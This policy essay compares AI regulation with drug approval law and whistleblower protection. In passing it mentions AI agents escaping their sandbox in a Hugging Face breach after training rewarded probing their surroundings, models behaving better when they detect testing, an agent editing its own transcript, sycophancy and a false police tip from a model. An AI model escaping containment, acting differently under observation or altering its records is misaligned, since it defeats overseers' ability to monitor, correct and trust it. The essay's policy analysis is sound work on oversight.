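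Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let the government agency act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, used an unsuitable evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Among other limits on the agency's power, the framework suggests that it could not act on its own view of the risk.

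A developer that produced no evidence could therefore lose the right to release new models. But if it produced evidence that was inconclusive, its model would stay on the market. In its October review, for example, METR agreed that the risk was probably low but did not think Anthropic had ruled out misalignment. That verdict would probably not count as a violation under Anthropic's plan, whereas an FDA reviewer with similar doubts about a drug would send the application back.

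In that respect, Anthropic's plan is much closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one. A reasonable argument for going no further is that a rule like the 1962 law could amount to a ban on frontier models if no developer can yet make a convincing case that its models are well aligned. Whether that counts against such a rule depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the next few models will be.

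### Limits on capability

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of threshold on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and raise them over time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that safeguards would have to come before each increase. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer earlier than drug law does, because a model could reach a limit before anyone planned to sell it.

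Such a rule needs a way to measure capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure is cheap to compute, and it tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more text.

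Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model much better at hacking by rewarding successful attacks in training, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two companies could also get different figures for equally capable models by using different test passages or by dividing the same passage into different tokens.

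Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them improve their models without reaching the limit. This is a serious drawback because the limit could encourage the kind of training that contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's own inquiry found that reinforcement learning had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings before the breach.

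A better measure than perplexity may be hard to find. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. A regulator can still enforce a limit without equal steps, because it only has to know whether a model is above or below it. But nobody can say whether the next limit would allow a small increase in capability or an enormous one. Several measures together would be harder to game than perplexity alone, and safeguards could depend on whichever gave the most worrying result.

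The agreement would also need an outside enforcer. If the companies policed themselves, the one that gained most by exceeding a limit would have the strongest reason to judge its own safeguards adequate. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also violate antitrust law unless the government approved it.

### How a model differs from a drug

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and weighs the risks against the benefits for patients who need that treatment. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess in this way, since it may help one person with algebra and another with extortion. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. According to Xinhua, he said the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people used it in high-risk settings. American doctors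 write roughly a fifth of prescriptions for uses other than the approved ones, but the FDA still has a stated use to assess when it decides whether to approve a drug.

Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by covering only four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This makes the regulator's task manageable, but it also limits the dangers the rule can address. Because the company had to show that thalidomide was safe, Kelsey could delay its approval over a danger that nobody had listed. A developer that had to address only four risks could release a model that posed an unlisted one.

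A drug also has a stable composition. A manufacturer that wants to change an approved drug significantly must go back to the FDA, whereas AI developers often change a model's weights, instructions or filters after release. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, suddenly made the model sycophantic. A regulator could require a new assessment after every significant change, but a model's capabilities also depend on the tools and computing time its users provide.

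Drug trials compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, and count outcomes that the researchers chose in advance. Unlike a patient's liver, some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. For a while developers could argue that a model was safe because it failed tests that any dangerous model would pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how that argument is becoming harder to make as models master the tests. Success on a hard test may therefore be a reason to worry about a model, whereas success in a trial can be evidence that a drug is safe.

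AI can also do harm before anyone sells it, as in the Hugging Face attack, and a rule about releases would not prevent that. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban only releases to people outside the company. Anthropic's framework requires developers to report on risky models they use internally, but most of its proposed penalties concern deployment.

Drug law's rules on human trials are a closer precedent here than its rules on approval for sale. Some of the American thalidomide cases came from Richardson-Merrell's so-called trials, and since the 1960s companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people. The FDA can put a trial on hold if it thinks the risk is unreasonable. An AI equivalent could require a developer to show that it can contain and stop a new model before letting the model work as an agent on systems that can reach the internet. OpenAI's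 September proposal on safety documentation for training runs would be a rule of this type.

### Delay, large firms and captured regulators

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, says a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his objections that models would wait in long queues, that China would not accept the same constraints, and that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet.

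Delay would matter more for a model than for most drugs. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October. If a model stayed at the frontier for six months, a two-month review before release would take up a third of that time. Anthropic's framework largely avoids this problem by having evaluators periodically review all of a company's models, so new models need not wait for review. But an outside reviewer may then examine a new model only after people have started using it.

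Amodei worries about delays in drug approval. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps to discover. He can consistently want stricter regulation of AI, since he thinks AI will make new drugs more predictable while AI itself is becoming more dangerous. But a company that sells AI to drug researchers benefits from both the demand for faster approval and the confidence that AI regulation might create.

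Kahn responds to objections about China by saying that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that Washington could exempt models built for national security. The exemption would protect military work but could leave some of the most dangerous models unchecked, and Kahn thinks it is probably a bad idea.

The evidence from drugs gives some support to the complaint about large firms. Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the 1962 amendments badly damaged research productivity at small drug companies. Large ones suffered much less, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or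 spend more than $1 billion on research. Drug law had no comparable exemption. The AI exemption would protect small competitors well, but it would also let a small company release a dangerous model without an evaluation if it found a cheap way to train one.

A regulator can also become too close to the companies it regulates. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. The fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs, which critics say makes it too eager to please the industry. AI evaluators face a more direct version of this problem if each developer chooses and pays its own. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones at random in important cases, so that a developer can't shop for a lenient one.

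Politicians can also misuse a power to block models, but the government has already blocked models without an approval system. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and no worse than those of models already on sale. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the models had returned by early July. No law specified what Anthropic needed to prove or how quickly a court should hear its objections. A formal burden of proof would at least answer those questions in advance.

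### The default and the five conditions

Of the five conditions for borrowing a reform, the need for someone to act on findings most clearly supports placing the burden of proof on developers. Reports and investigations achieve little if nobody responds to them, but under the 1962 law a drug stays off the market even if the FDA does nothing. The same default would work for an AI release, but less well inside a company, where a model may already be running and somebody has to notice a problem and switch it off.

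Safety test results for AI models are harder to trust than drug trial results. FDA inspectors can visit the clinics that ran a trial and compare its results with patients' records. An AI regulator could demand the logs and rerun the tests, but it would still have to account for models that behave differently under observation. Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps with this problem only if doubt about the tests counts against the developer.

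Reviewers' independence depends on how the oversight system is designed. The FDA's reviewers work for the government, while the auditors in the White House Accord will work for the companies that hire them. Lessons about one model may also stop applying when its successor arrives, as happens with safety cases, but the developer still has a duty to produce new evidence.

A burden of proof depends less than other process-level reforms on frequent, survivable failures, because it can stop a dangerous product before the first accident. But survivable failures helped get the drug laws passed. Congress had been considering new drug legislation for four years when Massengill's elixir killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Kefauver's bill was in serious trouble until the thalidomide disaster revived it. The legislators, the regulator and nearly all the public survived both disasters and could learn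 from them.

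## Whistleblower protection and the corporate-fraud precedent

When a regulator requires a company to prove that its product is safe, most of the evidence still comes from the company. In 1960 the FDA approved MER/29, a cholesterol drug made by Richardson-Merrell. Beulah Jordan, a laboratory technician at the company, had quit after her superiors told her to falsify the results of a test on monkeys. The FDA learned of this in 1962 because her husband shared a car pool with an FDA inspector. The agency soon inspected the company's laboratories, and the company withdrew the drug that April, after hundreds of patients had developed cataracts.

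Whistleblower laws are meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck. They forbid employers to punish insiders who report wrongdoing or danger, and some also pay the insiders. This process-level reform could be very broad, because insiders may know about failures that no rule obliges a company to report, such as the decision to let OpenAI's tests continue after the alert of 27 June. But a whistleblower law protects only the kinds of reports it covers, and American legislators have usually written these laws to cover the kind of wrongdoing behind the latest scandal.

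### Enron, WorldCom and Madoff

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". He passed her concerns to Enron's usual law firm, which saw little need for a wider inquiry. One of the firm's lawyers advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt in December. In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper and her internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom found about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs that executives had recorded as investments. Cooper reported this to the board's audit committee, and WorldCom announced the fraud that month.

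The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If the company punishes them for it, they can complain to the Labor Department, and can go to court if the department has not decided the case within 180 days. Employees who win get their jobs back, with lost pay.

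Few employees won at first. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined the first three years of cases in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). The Labor Department's investigators found for the employee in 3.6% of them, and its judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. Moberly attributed this partly to officials who read the law too narrowly.

Sarbanes-Oxley also did nothing to make the SEC listen to whistleblowers. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had been warning the agency since 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, but the fraud continued until it collapsed in 2008. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if the person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then adopted a rule against agreements that stop people from talking to it.

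### Who exposes fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The sample could include only frauds that somebody had exposed.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Speaking up also harmed many employees' careers. Of those the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

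By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. The awards' effect on fraud is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank applied to every company at once. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, used companies that already faced similar rewards under state laws as a comparison group. It estimated that the federal programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the other companies. This is better evidence of prevention than exists for aviation incident reports or safety cases.

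The awards also cover other breaches of securities law, including bribery abroad and market manipulation, but nothing beyond securities law. Congress protects workers who report dangers in nuclear power, aviation, railways and consumer goods through separate laws, more than 20 of which the Labor Department enforces. Each law is a process-level reform, but Congress has added them piecemeal to fix particular problems.

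### Three rulings

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection to people who work for a public company's contractors. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) it unanimously narrowed Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had reported suspected violations to senior managers at Digital Realty Trust, which then fired him. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects internal reports, but it gives employees less time to file a complaint than Dodd-Frank does and half the back pay. Employees therefore have a reason to go to the government before they tell their own company.

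The third ruling concerned the burden of proof. UBS, a Swiss bank, fired Trevor Murray in 2012 after he complained that traders were pressing him to slant his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict, saying he had to prove that the bank meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show only that the complaint contributed to the firing, and the employer then has to prove that it would have fired the person anyway. In 2025, 13 years after the firing, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, over how the judge had defined "contributing" for the jury.

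### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down in 2024 after reporters revealed the terms.

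In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked companies for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a qualified independent body, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

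Securities law provided some help. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke its rule against silencing whistleblowers, and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to the company about the agreements. But the SEC's rule protects conversations with the SEC, which has no particular expertise in judging whether a model might escape.

### What California protects

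The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) addresses part of this. Its whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk must again involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

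A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or another covered employee with authority to deal with it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Because directors would have seen the reports, OpenAI's leaders could not have treated a warning sent through such a channel as a matter for management alone.

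The burden of proof resembles the one in *Murray*. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. California adopted a similar rule for whistleblowers in general in 2003, in response to the accounting scandals, as Smith (2026) recounts in a guide to the state's employment law. The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

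Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced dozens of lines and restricted the protection to covered employees. The California State Assembly warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall the details when the San Francisco Public Press asked him who had wanted the changes, and his office would not name anyone.

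SB 53 uses four kinds of critical safety incident to determine which employees it covers, but those employees can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. A reasonable belief in the danger is enough, so they don't need the "crystal ball" that one critic described. The Public Press was therefore too harsh in concluding that the final law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The disaster they fear must still be very large. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

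LawAI also shows that SB 53 protects whistleblowers more broadly than it appears to. California already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the existing protection now covers any employee who reports either violation to the government.

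Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Suppose 20 people know about a danger and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the law protects only five of them and the others keep quiet, the chance falls to about 23%. In practice colleagues influence each other, so one well-publicised firing could deter many of them from reporting.

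The state's fine for retaliation is also low, at no more than $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, though an employee can sue for damages and ask a court to block the retaliation while the case is pending. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies.

### The federal bill

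Six senators, three from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with Grassley as the main sponsor. The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let somebody acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

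The insider could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager. The bill offers no cash awards for reporting, but remedies for retaliation would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation workers, so the *Murray* ruling would probably apply. Since the bill expressly covers internal reports, it would also protect an employee in Somers's position.

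| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law |
| California's general law | Any employee | Any breach of law, including SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers |
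| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to deal with substantial, specific dangers |

In June 2026 Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced. The same month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

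### What insiders revealed in 2026

Insiders' messages have already changed the public account of the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the agents went rogue, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The Straits Times' version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time.

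Until then, the failure could have looked like a series of poor decisions by staff responding to alerts. The e-mails suggested that senior people had heard about the weak monitoring in advance. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research were unlikely to find this, because the questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards. Yet neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects disclosures to the press, so anyone who showed the e-mails to a reporter probably took a legal risk.

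Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. The company called this a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers deny going outside the mandates of their jobs. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Wang says she opened an executive's e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes, and Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source.

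It isn't clear that the three were whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that the public does not know exactly what they shared, or whether it concerned the escapes. She quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. But Korbak says he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation. Whatever the facts of his case, employees who deal with evaluators now have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

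### Dangerous but legal

Cooper could point to an accounting rule that WorldCom had broken, but an AI researcher often has no such rule to cite. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies said in November that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. They may be right, but building a very powerful model is not a crime. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 groups backing the Senate bill said that past disclosures in Silicon Valley often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

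For this reason, the definition of danger matters much more in AI than in fraud. Under SB 53, an OpenAI employee who learned in June that the tests were continuing after an alert would be protected only if they had reason to believe that the tests posed a catastrophic risk or that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. Under the Senate bill, the question would be whether the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, which describes what went wrong much better.

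That wording also has a weakness. It covers a failure to respond to a danger, so it may not protect an employee who reports a danger on the day they discover it. The other category covers people acquiring AI technology, so it doesn't apply when a model escapes by itself. Sayidali and colleagues reply to worries about vagueness by pointing out that federal employees have for decades been protected when they report substantial and specific dangers. Courts applying that standard have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A report of a broken sandbox can meet that test fairly easily. A researcher's estimate that the next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe is much harder to judge, although it may be the more important warning.

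The analogy with fraud is closest when a company makes false claims about safety. An employee who knows that a published risk assessment is misleading is in much the same position as an accountant who knows that published profits are misstated. California now protects that employee, and Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect employees of publicly traded developers, such as Google's parent company, if the claim misleads investors.

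### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to worry about employees disclosing confidential information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who used the law unfairly, and that developers' trade secrets deserved protection. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* also warns of serious side effects and notes that California already had significant general protections.

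The usual reply is that the law can restrict where a secret goes without restricting who may report it. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity for confidentially revealing a trade secret to the government, but only to report a suspected breach of law. Congress would have to extend that immunity to cover reports of dangers that break no law.

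Security is a more serious objection, since a good description of a sandbox vulnerability may also show how to exploit it. Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the October firings concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This risk is a reason to prefer a government office with secure systems to a newspaper or a private group, but a weaker reason to forbid public warnings altogether. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress protested, and officials dropped the plan within a day. The government later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because no statute had specifically prohibited the disclosure. The law that protected him covers only federal employees.

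### After the warning

Of the five conditions for borrowing a reform, the one whistleblower protection meets least well is ensuring that someone acts. The SEC can investigate a tip, demand documents and fine the company. But according to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An insider could report a danger correctly and still reach an official who lacks both the expertise to assess the warning and the power to act on it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone is making them.

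Cash awards might bring in more reports, but Dodd-Frank's formula would not work under SB 53. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Dodd-Frank pays only when penalties exceed that amount. Even without the threshold, a 30% award on a $1 million penalty would be $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow larger awards. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, a tenth of the largest fine would be $150 million. Large awards also attract weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people.

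Whistleblowers are harder to protect from employers in AI than in accounting. An accountant can move to thousands of other companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, and LawAI notes that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry. Court cases are also too slow to keep up with new models. Murray's took more than 12 years, and even in two years an AI developer could have replaced the model at issue several times. A warning about executives who rush tests would still be relevant by then, but a warning about a particular model might not be.

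Insiders can warn of a disaster before the first one happens, so they depend less than investigators on failures being frequent and survivable. They can also report what they remember when the record is unreliable, such as when an AI agent has edited its transcript. But this only works if someone saw the problem. Enron's fraud needed the help of many accountants and lawyers, any of whom could have reported it. As developers hand more of their research to AI agents, fewer people will know firsthand what happens inside a company. Models could report problems themselves, but given the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, someone would have to check their reports.
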